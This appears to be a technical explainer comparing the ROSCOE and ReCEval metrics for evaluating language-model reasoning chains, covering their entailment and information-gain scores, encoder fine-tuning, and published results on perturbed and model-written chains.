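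A conclusion can follow from its premises and still clash with something else in the problem. To detect this, ReCEval uses the NLI model to compare each conclusion with every sentence of the source and every earlier conclusion, and takes the highest probability of contradiction:

Inter-step correctness = 1 − max P_contradict(r, conclusion), over all source sentences and earlier conclusions r.

If the highest probability is 0.03, the score is 0.97. ROSCOE scores contradictions with the source and contradictions within the chain separately, while ReCEval merges the two. ReCEval also leaves premises out of the comparison. Suppose the source states that Ana baked 12 rolls in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, and a step reads "Ana baked 15 rolls in the morning and 8 in the afternoon, so she baked 23." The conclusion follows from the premises, so intra-step correctness should be high. Inter-step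 correctness uses only "she baked 23", and no single sentence in the source gives the total. The mistake is the misquoted 15, which neither score compares with the source.

### Information gain

A chain can be correct and consistent but still contain steps that don't help reach the answer. ReCEval's informativeness score measures how much each step helps a language model predict the chain's answer. Plain PVI would not be enough for this, because it could give credit to a step that only repeats useful information from an earlier one.

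The solution is to measure information beyond a baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) introduced this idea in order to study what the internal representations of a neural network contain. It defines the conditional V-information of X about Y, given a baseline B, as

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X).

Because the predictor has B in both terms, X gets no credit for anything that B already supplies. The pointwise version compares the probability of y given B and X with its probability given B alone. In ReCEval, X is the new step, B is the text of the earlier steps, and y is the answer â that the chain reaches:

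Information gain of step i = ln p(â | steps 1 to i) − ln p(â | steps 1 to i − 1).

Prasad and colleagues' code uses two separate models for the PVI within a step, but one model for both terms of the information gain. This requires less training but departs from the definition, in which each term uses the best predictor for its own input. If the shared model handles short, unfinished chains worse than longer ones, part of a step's apparent gain comes from that difference in performance rather than from the step.

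ReCEval measures a step's information gain against a baseline of the earlier steps, which usually do not state the answer. A step that just announces the answer can therefore have a large information gain, even if it gives no reason. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had already used conditional PVI to evaluate explanations, but with a baseline that contains the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", its baseline is the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation that says only this adds nothing and should score about 0.

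### From steps to a chain

For each score, a chain gets the lowest value of any of its steps, on the reasoning that a proof is only as good as its worst step. Suppose a chain about the Moon has two steps. The first concludes that the Moon orbits Earth and raises the probability of the answer, Earth's gravity, from 0.20 to 0.50. The second only restates this, and the probability falls to 0.48.

| | Intra-step correctness (entailment) | Inter-step correctness | Information gain |
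|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92 |
| Step 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | ln(0.48/0.50) = −0.04 |
| Chain | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.04 |

The restated step scores very well on both measures of correctness, and only its low information gain shows that it is redundant. Averaging over the steps would give the chain an information gain of 0.44, and the redundant step would be easy to overlook. Taking the minimum also makes the weakest step easy to find, if the user keeps each step's values.

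The minimum has a cost, which follows from the arithmetic of information gain. When one adds up the gains of all the steps, the middle terms cancel:

total gain = ln p(â | whole chain) − ln p(â | no steps).

So the steps divide a fixed total, and the smallest share can't exceed the average. If a chain raises the probability of its answer from 0.20 to 0.90, the total is ln 4.5, or 1.50. The chain's score can then be at most 0.75 with two steps and 0.15 with ten, even if every step is useful. Splitting the same argument into smaller steps lowers the maximum score, and a chain that jumps to its answer in one step could get the full 1.50.

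Stating the answer early similarly limits the information gain of later steps. Once the answer has a probability of 0.95, no later step can gain more than ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, however well it explains the answer.

Taking the minimum also makes false alarms more likely in long chains, as with ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, note that newer reasoning models explore several paths, backtrack and correct themselves. A single abandoned path can determine the score of such a chain under ReCEval's rule, even if the model later corrected the mistake.

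### Tests of the design

Prasad and colleagues tested whether dividing steps into RCUs improves the scores. They used EntailmentBank, where each premise and conclusion of a proof is a separate node in a tree, so the nodes can serve as gold RCUs. The scores agreed best with the known errors when they used gold RCUs, less well with automatic RCUs, and least well without any. The division therefore helps, and some of the remaining error comes from the labeller and the rules rather than from the scores. EntailmentBank's sentences are short and regular, though, so automatic division is probably easier there than on a chatbot's looser prose.

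The formulas may explain why sentences worked better as steps than single RCUs or the whole chain. A step with only one RCU contains a claim but no premises to support it. If the whole chain is one step, every claim before the last becomes a premise, so a mistaken claim in the middle is no longer checked for support. Information gain is also computed only once, for the whole chain, so one useless sentence can go unnoticed.

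ReCEval also tested how far back to check for contradictions, comparing one step, two steps and all earlier steps, and it uses all of them. Checking only one step back would miss a conclusion in step 5 that contradicts step 2. Checking every earlier step increases the risk of false alarms, though, because it requires more comparisons. A ten-step chain with five source sentences needs 95 instead of 59.

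In a good chain, every step should bring the answer closer, so information gain should be positive throughout. Prasad and colleagues tested this last and found a positive gain at every step in 72.7 percent of gold chains. When they added a useless step, the share fell to between 35 and 39 percent, so the measure does respond to useless steps.

Checking for a positive gain at every step is much less reliable for judging a single chain. This test is the same as requiring a chain score above 0, since a chain's score is its lowest gain. More than a quarter of the gold chains fail it, and more than a third of the damaged ones pass. In an even mix of gold and damaged chains, about 70 percent of those that fail would contain an added step. As a yes/no score, the test would have a Somers' D of 0.34 to 0.38, which is the share of gold chains that pass minus the share of damaged chains that pass. The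 full numerical score can do better because it also ranks the chains on each side of 0.

Some of the gold chains may fail because a step that sets up a later one does not always make the answer more probable by itself. For example, "Earth is a planet" is a necessary part of the argument about the Moon, but it may not help a language model predict "gravity" until the next step connects the two.

### A smooth path to a wrong answer

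Information gain measures progress toward the answer that the chain gives, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model writes "12 + 8 = 21" and answers 21. The step might raise the probability of 21 from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of ln 18, or 2.9. The same step might lower the probability of the correct answer, 20, from 0.60 to 0.05, a loss of 2.5, but ReCEval uses only the gain.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own metric has the same property. An explanation for a wrong answer can get a positive score if it supports that answer and adds something new, so they recommend using the metric alongside accuracy. ReCEval's correctness scores are supposed to catch such errors, which in this example would require an NLI model that detects the wrong sum.

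*Think or Not?* (2025) separates two kinds of gain for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The general gain is the drop in the model's uncertainty over all the options, and the targeted gain is the change in its confidence in the correct one. Suppose three options start out equally likely, and a step then raises the probability of a wrong option to 0.90 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each. The uncertainty falls from 1.10 to 0.39 nats, so the general gain is 0.70. But the probability of the correct option drops from 0.33 to 0.05, so the targeted gain is negative.

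Ton and colleagues measure information gain toward the correct answer only. They train a separate model to predict that answer from an unfinished chain, and check how much its prediction improves with each step. Under their assumptions, once a model attempts a necessary operation that it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. They mainly average the gain over many problems to find which operations a model can't perform. They also define a version for single chains, in which a wrong step should have a gain of 0 or less.

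The more recent *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates models that reason about sound recordings, also uses the correct answer. It uses a small language model to calculate the answer's perplexity before and after each of two parts of a response, then converts each change to a value between 0 and 1. No change gives 0.5, and a drop of 1 in perplexity gives 0.73. It averages the two values, so a helpful part can make up for a useless one, which is not possible in ReCEval because it takes the minimum. *Beyond Accuracy* credits ROSCOE for this design, but the calculation is much closer to ReCEval's, since ROSCOE's informativeness scores are cosines.

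These alternatives need the correct answer to every problem. Benchmarks include those answers, but they aren't available when someone wants to know whether to trust a new answer. ReCEval's choice avoids this requirement and can also reveal a mismatch between a chain and its answer. If the steps support 20 and the model then answers 21, the steps should bring little gain toward 21.

### Unstated common knowledge

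The entailment score has the opposite problem, since it can reject steps that most readers would accept. For example, "Ana baked two dozen rolls, so she baked 24" relies on the unstated fact that a dozen is 12. Even the repaired Moon step is incomplete, although readers fill the gap without noticing. If the Moon is a moon, Earth is a planet and moons orbit planets, then the Moon orbits some planet, but not necessarily Earth.

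How much this matters depends on how strictly the NLI model applies entailment, and the data for such models often use a lenient standard. In one example from Chen and colleagues, "A dog running in the surf" counts as entailing "A dog is at the beach", although the first sentence doesn't mention a beach. The sound version of the Moon chain scored 0.91 for correctness within a step, which also suggests that a gap of this size need not lower a score much. The risk is greater when a chain relies on less familiar background knowledge, for instance in medicine or law.

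Human annotators disagree about what a chain has to spell out. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something," which EntailmentBank's annotators treated as a necessary step but the annotators of a later dataset did not. Chains written in EntailmentBank's thorough style are therefore well suited to an entailment test. A model that leaves out obvious steps may score lower even if its reasoning is just as good.

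The PVI score is less strict, because a language model can use its own knowledge to connect the premises to the conclusion. But it may also score bad inferences well if they sound natural. "Whales live in the sea, so whales are fish" is false, but the mention of the sea could easily make "fish" more probable and give the step a positive PVI, while a good NLI model should reject it.

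## What ROSCOE's sentence encoder is trained on, and what the training changes

Thirteen of ROSCOE's 18 scores, including six of the 11 that need no gold chain, compare vectors from a sentence encoder. Golovneva and colleagues trained this encoder on gold chains and also calculated the scores with two encoders that lacked this training. The training greatly improved some scores on chains with machine-made errors. On chains that language models wrote, at least one of the other two encoders usually did as well or better.

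### From sentence pairs to chains

ROSCOE's encoder started as sup-simcse-roberta-base, a ready-made encoder that this section calls SimCSE. Its training had already relied on human work, though not on reasoning chains. According to *SimCSE* (2021), the training data come from language inference datasets, for which annotators read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true if the first was, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Training moves the original sentence's vector toward the true sentence's vector and away from the false one's. The false sentence is called a "hard negative" because it shares its subject with the original and is easy to confuse with the true one. Adding hard negatives raised SimCSE's score on a sentence similarity test from 84.9 to 86.2. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) tries to replace the annotators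 by automatically generating triplets of an original, a true and a false sentence.

Golovneva and colleagues used the same method with different texts. The source replaces the original sentence, its gold chain replaces the true sentence, and a perturbed chain, which has an error inserted by rule, replaces the false one. For the problem about Ana's rolls, the gold chain might be "12 + 8 = 20" and the perturbed chain "12 + 8 = 27". The encoder turns each whole text into one vector.

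Call the vectors for problem *i* Sᵢ (source), Gᵢ (gold chain) and Pᵢ (perturbed chain), and let w(A, B) = e^(20 cos(A, B)). The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

lossᵢ = −ln [ w(Sᵢ, Gᵢ) / Σⱼ ( w(Sᵢ, Gⱼ) + w(Sᵢ, Pⱼ) ) ].

*Improving Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings with Focal-InfoNCE* (2023) gives the basic form of this loss, without the perturbed chains. The 20 comes from dividing each cosine by a "temperature" of 0.05, which magnifies small differences. The sum covers every problem in the batch, meaning the examples that the encoder processes together. With a batch of 64, each source has 128 candidate chains, and only its own gold chain counts as correct.

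Chains about other problems are usually easy to distinguish from the gold chain, so most of the loss comes from the source's own perturbed chain. Suppose the source has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with its gold chain and 0.78 with the perturbed one, and the other chains are too distant to matter. The gold chain's share of the weight is then 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If training moves the similarities to 0.85 and 0.65, the share rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. To reduce the loss this much, the encoder has to embed the two chains differently even if the rule changed only a single digit.

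Training ran for five epochs, or passes through the data. Every 100 steps, Golovneva and colleagues tested the encoder on separate validation problems, and they kept the version with the highest value of

Σᵢ [cos(Sᵢ, Gᵢ) − cos(Sᵢ, Pᵢ)] / (2B),

where B is the batch size. This rule replaced SimCSE's usual validation on sentence similarity. It selects the version that best separates gold chains from perturbed ones, even if that version has become worse at comparing ordinary sentences.

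### Seven existing datasets

The gold chains came from seven datasets that other researchers had already published. The model card on Hugging Face lists the same seven. Golovneva and colleagues report the sizes below for the full datasets, so the parts used for training are smaller.

| Dataset | Problems | Subject | Gold chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 272,430 | Logic puzzles | Facts, rules and deductions |
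| AQUA | 97,975 | Algebra word problems | Worked solution |
| MATH | 12,500 | High-school competition problems | Worked solution |
| EQASC | 9,060 | Factual questions | Separate facts that together give the answer |
| ASDIV | 2,305 | Short word problems | One equation |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | Questions with an unstated strategy | Facts needed for the answer |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 | School science questions | Facts and intermediate conclusions |

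Golovneva and colleagues mark all seven datasets as having human-written chains, but a program generated ProofWriter's puzzles and proofs. This shows in one gold chain, which includes the step "The cow eats the cow." ProofWriter supplies 68 percent of the 398,400 problems in the table, so a program wrote most of the distinct gold chains.

Its share of the training was much smaller, because Golovneva and colleagues drew 500,000 samples with replacement from each of the seven datasets, 3.5 million in all. The average ProofWriter problem came up about twice, while the average EntailmentBank problem came up at least 270 times, perhaps with different errors. This gives small datasets equal weight, but it also makes it easier for the encoder to memorize their few problems.

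None of this training used step labels, because the rules created the errors. The human contribution was the gold chains in the other six datasets, about 126,000 problems in all, and ROSCOE needed no new chains.

### Results on perturbed chains

Golovneva and colleagues compared the tuned encoder with SimCSE, which is the same model before the extra training, and with all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet). Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes MPNet as a general-purpose encoder trained on more than a billion text pairs. Its training also rewards a high cosine between texts that belong together, according to Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*. MPNet differs from the tuned encoder in both its underlying model and its data, so only the comparison with SimCSE isolates the effect of the fine-tuning.

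The table shows the highest Somers' D in the semantic alignment (SA) and semantic similarity (SS) groups, taken over all reference-free scores and all inserted errors.

| Group | Encoder | EntailmentBank | MATH | AQUA | ProofWriter | EQASC | ASDIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Tuned | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 0.879 |
| SA | SimCSE | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.515 |
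| SA | MPNet | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.972 | 0.771 | 1.000 | 0.198 |
| SS | Tuned | 0.955 | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.624 | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| SS | SimCSE | 0.901 | 0.949 | 0.991 | 0.621 | 1.000 | 0.289 |
| SS | MPNet | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.982 | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.280 |

The encoders look almost equal except on ASDIV, mostly because repeated steps are easy to detect. On EntailmentBank, MATH, AQUA and EQASC, the best SA score is Repetition-Token, tested on chains with a duplicated step, and any reasonable encoder can recognize an exact copy. ASDIV's chains have only one step and can't contain a repetition, so the best score there depends on detecting harder errors, such as wrong numbers and operations. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that training on equations taught the encoder how they relate to word problems.

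Repetition-Token also explains why the tuned encoder and SimCSE tie exactly on these four datasets. Its D is the same to three decimals for both encoders, for every kind of error in all ten datasets with results for it. Golovneva and colleagues note that its average did not change and suspect that training on whole texts helped with chains but not with words and sentences. That would explain a small difference, but hardly an exact match in every test. More likely, both versions of the score took their token vectors from the same model, presumably the untuned SimCSE, in which case the ties are not evidence of what fine-tuning does.

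The individual scores differ much more. Info-Chain, which compares the vector of the whole chain with that of the whole source, gained the most. The average of its best D on each of the six datasets rose from 0.27 with SimCSE to 0.83 with the tuned encoder. On EntailmentBank chains with a negated step, its D rose from 0.524 to 0.955. In that test, 92 percent of the negated chains scored below 0.92, and 95 percent of the undamaged chains scored above 0.92.

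Info-Chain also became sensitive to step order, which does not affect most of ROSCOE's reference-free scores. Its D for shuffled steps rose from about zero to 0.937 on EntailmentBank and from 0.034 to 0.746 on MATH. It reached only 0.330 on ProofWriter, perhaps because the facts and rules in a ProofWriter proof can often come in more than one valid order.

Scores that compare single steps with the source also improved, but less evenly. Faithfulness-Step's D for negated steps rose from 0.308 to 0.907 on EQASC and from 0.224 to 0.826 on AQUA. But on EntailmentBank chains with an irrelevant sentence from another problem, it fell from 0.777 to 0.392. Unrelated sentences should be easy to detect with a similarity score, and SimCSE had detected them well without training on reasoning chains.

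### Results on chains that models wrote

The training did not use the five datasets with expert labels, which are DROP, GSM8K, ESNLI, SemEval and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about everyday stories). The table again gives the highest D across all reference-free scores and kinds of error.

| Group | Encoder | DROP | GSM8K | ESNLI | CosmosQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Tuned | 0.578 | 0.392 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.337 |
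| SA | SimCSE | 0.578 | 0.392 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.337 |
| SA | MPNet | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.799 | 0.638 | 0.485 |
| SS | Tuned | 0.824 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.411 |
| SS | SimCSE | 0.799 | 0.638 | 0.531 | 0.658 | 0.535 |
| SS | MPNet | 0.791 | 0.471 | 0.507 | 0.642 | 0.508 |

The better of the two untuned encoders does better than the tuned one on all five datasets for SA and on four of five for SS, although the SS margin on ESNLI is only 0.001. This comparison favors the untuned encoders because the better one is chosen after seeing the results. Compared with SimCSE alone, the tuned encoder does better in one of the ten comparisons, equally well in four and worse in five.

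All four ties come from Repetition-Token, as they did on the perturbed chains. On DROP, GSM8K, CosmosQA and SemEval, it has the highest D in the SA group, which it reaches on redundancy, and that D is the same with both encoders. On ESNLI, the highest D comes from Faithfulness-Token with the tuned encoder and from Info-Step with SimCSE, both for missing steps.

Some of the maxima depend on few chains. MPNet's 0.799 on ESNLI is for hallucination, which the experts found in four of the 151 chains. If one of those four moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, D would change by 2/4, or 0.5. MPNet's 0.500 on GSM8K is based on eight hallucinated chains. For errors that occur in at least ten GSM8K chains, MPNet's best significant SA result is 0.306, below the tuned encoder's 0.392. Even the larger SS gap on GSM8K, 0.638 for SimCSE against 0.514, is based on 13 redundant chains, and moving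 one of them in the ranking could change D by up to 0.15.

The experts' ratings of overall quality avoid this problem because every chain has a rating. Fine-tuning changes five of the six reference-free scores that use the encoder, so there are 25 comparisons with SimCSE across the five datasets. The tuned encoder has the higher D in 13, SimCSE has the higher D in 11, and one is a tie. Most of the differences are small. Faithfulness-Step does better with the tuned encoder on four datasets, while Repetition-Step does better with SimCSE on all five.

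The result is much clearer when a gold chain is available for scoring. On GSM8K and ESNLI, which have gold chains, all seven scores that use the gold chain track overall quality better with the original SimCSE encoder than with the same encoder after Golovneva and colleagues' extra training. The largest drop is on GSM8K, where the Commonsense score falls from 0.780 to 0.411. The Hallucination score falls from 0.806 to 0.466, below the 0.591 of the word-overlap score ROUGE-L.

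### Why the gains did not carry over

The perturbed test chains were made from the same datasets as the training chains, using the same rules. The test problems were new, so the encoder could not have memorized them. But Info-Chain is a rescaled version of the cosine similarity that training raises for gold chains and lowers for perturbed ones, so its large improvement mainly shows that training achieved its objective.

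Info-Chain's results on mathematics suggest that this improvement is narrow. The MATH errors below come from rules, and the GSM8K errors come from a language model.

| Error | D with SimCSE | D with the tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: one number replaced | 0.078 | 0.698 |
| MATH: one operation replaced | 0.051 | 0.757 |
| MATH: one step negated | 0.180 | 0.777 |
| GSM8K: factuality (56 chains) | 0.057 | 0.080 |
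| GSM8K: commonsense (58 chains) | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| GSM8K: coherency (57 chains) | −0.007 | 0.103 |
| GSM8K: missing step (81 chains) | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| GSM8K: redundancy (13 chains) | 0.041 | 0.385 |

Of the five GSM8K results with the tuned encoder, only the one for redundancy is statistically significant. Info-Chain became worse on ESNLI, where its D for missing steps fell from 0.531 to 0.310.

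One possible reason is that the encoder learned to recognize traces of the rules. A rule that negates a step usually adds a word such as "not" or "doesn't". If such words are rarer in the gold chains, the encoder can reduce its loss by moving any chain that contains them away from its source, whether or not the negation is false. A rule that replaces an operation usually produces an equation that doesn't balance, but a language model that misreads a problem can still write equations that do, as in the GSM8K chain where Rory pays for one sub instead of two.

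The datasets could also be responsible, since the encoder never trained on GSM8K or ESNLI. Distinguishing the two explanations would require separate tests, one on rules left out of training and one on whole datasets left out of training. Golovneva and colleagues used the same rules for training and testing, so their results can't show whether the cause is an unfamiliar kind of error or an unfamiliar kind of problem.

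ROSCOE also fine-tunes BARTScore, a metric that uses the language model BART to measure how probable a chain is given its source, on the same reasoning datasets. After fine-tuning, BARTScore's best D on perturbed chains fell on every dataset where it had a significant result, for instance from 0.358 to 0.186 on EntailmentBank and from 0.415 to 0.276 on EQASC. So training on reasoning text does not by itself make a metric better at finding errors. The encoder probably improved because it was trained to contrast gold chains with perturbed ones, though BARTScore also differs from it in other ways.

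Some of the losses may arise because the encoder was trained only on whole sources and whole chains, while most SA scores give it one sentence at a time. Training never paired a single step with a source sentence, an earlier step or a step of a gold chain. Golovneva and colleagues suspect that training on whole texts made the encoder worse at handling single sentences, which is consistent with its trouble with irrelevant sentences on EntailmentBank.

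It could also explain the poor results with gold chains. A correct step often differs from the gold step in wording, and a good encoder should still place the two close together. But ROSCOE's encoder was trained to place gold and perturbed chains at different distances from the source, even though they share nearly all their words. An encoder this sensitive to small changes may also react to harmless differences in wording.

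## What ReCEval's models are trained on, and whether either family needs fine-tuning

Two of ReCEval's four scores use only models that anyone can download. The other two, both based on PVI, use language models that Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned on gold chains. They also tried two untuned language models for one of these scores, and the larger did at least as well as a smaller fine-tuned model.

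### Downloaded and fine-tuned parts

ReCEval divides steps into claims with an existing semantic role labeller, which it uses unchanged. The rules that sort the claims into premises and conclusions need no training. The NLI model, a version of Microsoft's language model DeBERTa, is also unchanged. The entailment score and the score for consistency between steps therefore need no gold chains.

For the PVI scores, ReCEval fine-tunes T5-large, a Google model that takes one text as input and generates another. The score for correctness within a step needs two copies of the model, one that is given the premises and one that isn't. The information gain score needs one copy. The table shows what each copy is trained to generate, using the repaired Moon step as an example.

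| Model | Input | Text to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-step PVI, with premises | "The Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet and moons orbit planets, so" | "the Moon orbits Earth" |
| Intra-step PVI, without premises | "So," | "the Moon orbits Earth" |
| Information gain | The chain up to some step | The sentence that gives the answer |

To train the first two models, Prasad and colleagues pool all the steps from the gold chains in a dataset's training split. They divide each step into claims with the role labeller and use each step as one training example. They also tried a bare template that replaces "so" with an arrow and missing premises with "None", but it made no significant difference.

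The input "So," contains no information about the problem. The model can only learn what conclusions in this dataset usually look like, such as short statements about planets, plants or weather in EntailmentBank. This provides the baseline for the PVI score.

For information gain, a gold chain with three steps can supply several training examples, such as its first step, its first two steps and the whole chain, all with the same answer sentence as the target. Prasad and colleagues found that the score worked slightly better when they gave the model only the two steps before the new one, rather than all the earlier steps. This raised Somers' D on EntailmentBank by about 0.05, and they used this setting for their main results. They suspect that useless steps stand out more when the input lacks some of the necessary information.

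EntailmentBank supplies a full sentence for each answer, but GSM8K's answers are numbers. For GSM8K, the model therefore has to generate the question followed by the answer. The probability of this text has two parts:

ln p(question and answer | steps) = ln p(question | steps) + ln p(answer | question, steps).

A step can gain credit on the first part by making the question's wording easier to predict, even if it does little for the answer. Suppose a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.18. If it also makes each of the question's 20 tokens 2 percent more probable, that adds 20 × ln 1.02, or 0.40. More than two thirds of the step's information gain would then come from the question. (These numbers are invented, and Prasad and colleagues do not report the two parts separately.)

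Each model trains for 10 epochs. Prasad and colleagues write that they kept the version with the lowest ROUGE-L on development data, but "lowest" is probably a slip, since a higher ROUGE-L is better. ROUGE-L is also a slightly awkward choice because it depends on the words a model generates, while PVI depends on the probabilities the model gives to a fixed text. The version that is best on one measure may not be best on the other.

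### One encoder or one model per dataset

Golovneva and colleagues used one encoder for every dataset, and it can be downloaded from Hugging Face, so a ROSCOE user doesn't have to train anything. ReCEval's PVI models are more specific to one dataset. Prasad, Saha and colleagues' GitHub code includes separate scripts for training them, with EntailmentBank as the default dataset. A later version of the instructions links to trained PVI models "for entailment", which presumably means EntailmentBank. For other data, a user can train new models or, as the same instructions suggest, use an off-the-shelf language model.

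In the later version of their paper, Prasad and colleagues also score the DROP chains that Golovneva's experts labelled. DROP has passages, questions and answers but no gold chains, so a model can't be trained on it in the usual way. Prasad and colleagues do not say which model they used for the PVI scores on DROP. It may have been an untuned model or a T5-large trained on one of the other two datasets. Unless they wrote or generated gold chains for DROP and did not report it, they calculated these scores without any.

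### Replacing the fine-tuned models

T5-large can't be compared with an untuned copy of itself, because the probabilities it assigns to text are unreliable without fine-tuning. Prasad and colleagues therefore used GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model used for ROSCOE's perplexity scores. They calculated information gain with the same formula for a fine-tuned copy and an untuned copy.

Strictly speaking, the untuned version doesn't measure V-information, which is defined by the best predictor in a set of models. An untuned model may predict a dataset's answers poorly only because it wasn't trained on their style. But information gain is the difference between an answer's log-probability before and after a step. Unfamiliar phrasing lowers both, so some of the error cancels.

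The test used a harder version of the perturbed EntailmentBank chains. Many sentences in these chains are copied from the source, so damaging one causes an obvious drop in its similarity to the source. Prasad and colleagues removed this shortcut by damaging only conclusions that don't appear in the source. To test informativeness, they inserted a repeated conclusion, a paraphrase, or a true but irrelevant sentence.

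| Model for information gain | Fine-tuned on gold chains? | Somers' D across the three errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL raised its D by 0.09 for repetition, 0.06 for paraphrases and 0.05 for irrelevant sentences. In terms of AUC, the untuned model ranks a sound chain above a flawed one about 79 to 80 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model about 83 percent. So GPT-2 XL has most of its ability to distinguish sound chains from flawed ones without any training on reasoning chains.

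Without any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B, a newer and several times larger model from Meta, did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. It also matched the fine-tuned T5-large, which got 0.68 to 0.70 on the same validation data in its best setting. The comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would help that model. EntailmentBank had been public for more than a year before LLaMA's release, so LLaMA may have seen some of it in training. All three inserted errors came from rules, so the comparison doesn't cover the mistakes that language models make on GSM8K. It also doesn't cover the PVI score for correctness within a step.

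Prasad and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on 50 chains. In one prompt, they gave it a step's premises and conclusion and had it rate how well the premises entail the conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, they gave it part of a chain and the predicted answer and had it estimate how likely it was to arrive at that answer from those steps. They designed both prompts on 10 other EntailmentBank chains. The method needs only the model's text reply, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

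A trial of this size can show that the method works, but it can't establish small differences. With 25 sound chains and 25 flawed ones, for example, a D of 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25. A written rating is also coarser than a log-probability. If a model often outputs 0.8 or 0.9, many chains will tie, which limits how high D can go.

Prasad and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model when gold chains are available, because a fine-tuned model finds errors more effectively, and using an off-the-shelf language model when they aren't. The LLaMA-7B result makes the case for fine-tuning weaker than it was when the usual alternative was an untuned GPT-2. A user with gold chains may still prefer the fine-tuned model because it is smaller and needs less compute.

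### How much the fine-tuned scores add

Leaving out the PVI scores is another way to judge whether fine-tuning is needed. Prasad and colleagues report each of their four scores separately for the expert-labelled GSM8K chains, and the table below groups these scores by model. Each column gives the higher D of two scores, so both groups benefit equally from choosing the better one.

| Expert judgement on GSM8K | Chains with the error | Two NLI scores, no fine-tuning | Two PVI scores, fine-tuned T5 |
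|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Rated 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Overall coherence | Rated 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Logic | 57 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Hallucination | 8 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 2 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

For the two overall ratings and the three common errors, the NLI scores are about as good as the PVI scores or better. The only large gap among these five rows is for factuality, where checking for contradictions with the source works better than either PVI score. ReCEval's best result for overall quality, 0.36, comes from the entailment score, which uses no model trained on reasoning chains.

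The fine-tuned scores are clearly ahead on redundancy, arithmetic and repetition, but the arithmetic and repetition results are not statistically significant and come from only seven and two chains, respectively. The advantage on redundancy is more believable, even with only 13 chains, because information gain is the only score designed to detect useless steps. On Golovneva's original perturbed EntailmentBank chains, information gain had a D of 0.79 for repeated steps, while the best correctness score had 0.09.

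For correctness errors in the harder EntailmentBank chains, the PVI score is better than the NLI scores at detecting hallucinated conclusions but barely detects negated ones, which the NLI scores detect well. The two are practically equal when a conclusion and its premises swap places. Without PVI, a user would detect hallucinated conclusions less well, but the NLI scores alone would still beat ROSCOE's best results on all three errors: 0.71 against 0.62 for hallucination, 0.88 against 0.82 for negation and 0.38 against 0.22 for swaps.

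PVI's training explains its failure on negation. "The Moon does not orbit Earth" shares most of its words with the correct conclusion, and the premises make those words more probable whether or not the sentence contains "not". T5-large trains only on correct conclusions here, so its training never contrasts a statement with its negation. ROSCOE's encoder, by contrast, trains on perturbed chains, and NLI models train on pairs labelled as contradictions.

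### The claim that both families need fine-tuning

In *SOCREVAL*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) propose prompting GPT-4 to rate reasoning chains, partly because they consider older metrics harder to use. They write that both ROSCOE and ReCEval "necessitate" fine-tuning on datasets with human-annotated reasoning chains, and that this restricts the metrics' use across diverse datasets. They use the milder "often require" in the abstract, but the stronger word in the introduction, related-work review and results.

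The table lists every model in the two families. "As downloaded" means that neither team trained the model any further.

| Family | Model | Scores that use it | How the team used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE | Sentence encoder | All 13 SA and SS scores | Fine-tuned, with two untuned encoders tested as substitutes |
| ROSCOE | NLI model | Both LI scores | As downloaded |
| ROSCOE | GPT-2 Large | Both perplexity scores | As downloaded |
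| ROSCOE | CoLA classifier | Grammar | As downloaded |
| ReCEval | Semantic role labeller | Both intra-step scores and inter-step correctness | As downloaded |
| ReCEval | NLI model | Intra-step entailment and inter-step correctness | As downloaded |
| ReCEval | Two T5-large models | Intra-step PVI | Fine-tuned, with the entailment score as a tested alternative |
| ReCEval | One T5-large model | Information gain | Fine-tuned, with GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5 tested as substitutes |

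He and colleagues are right about the recommended settings. Golovneva and colleagues present the fine-tuned encoder as the standard version of ROSCOE, and Prasad and colleagues also used it when they compared ROSCOE with ReCEval. ReCEval uses a fine-tuned T5-large by default for both PVI scores, and training is part of PVI's definition. Reproducing the published PVI results requires gold chains or a model already trained on them.

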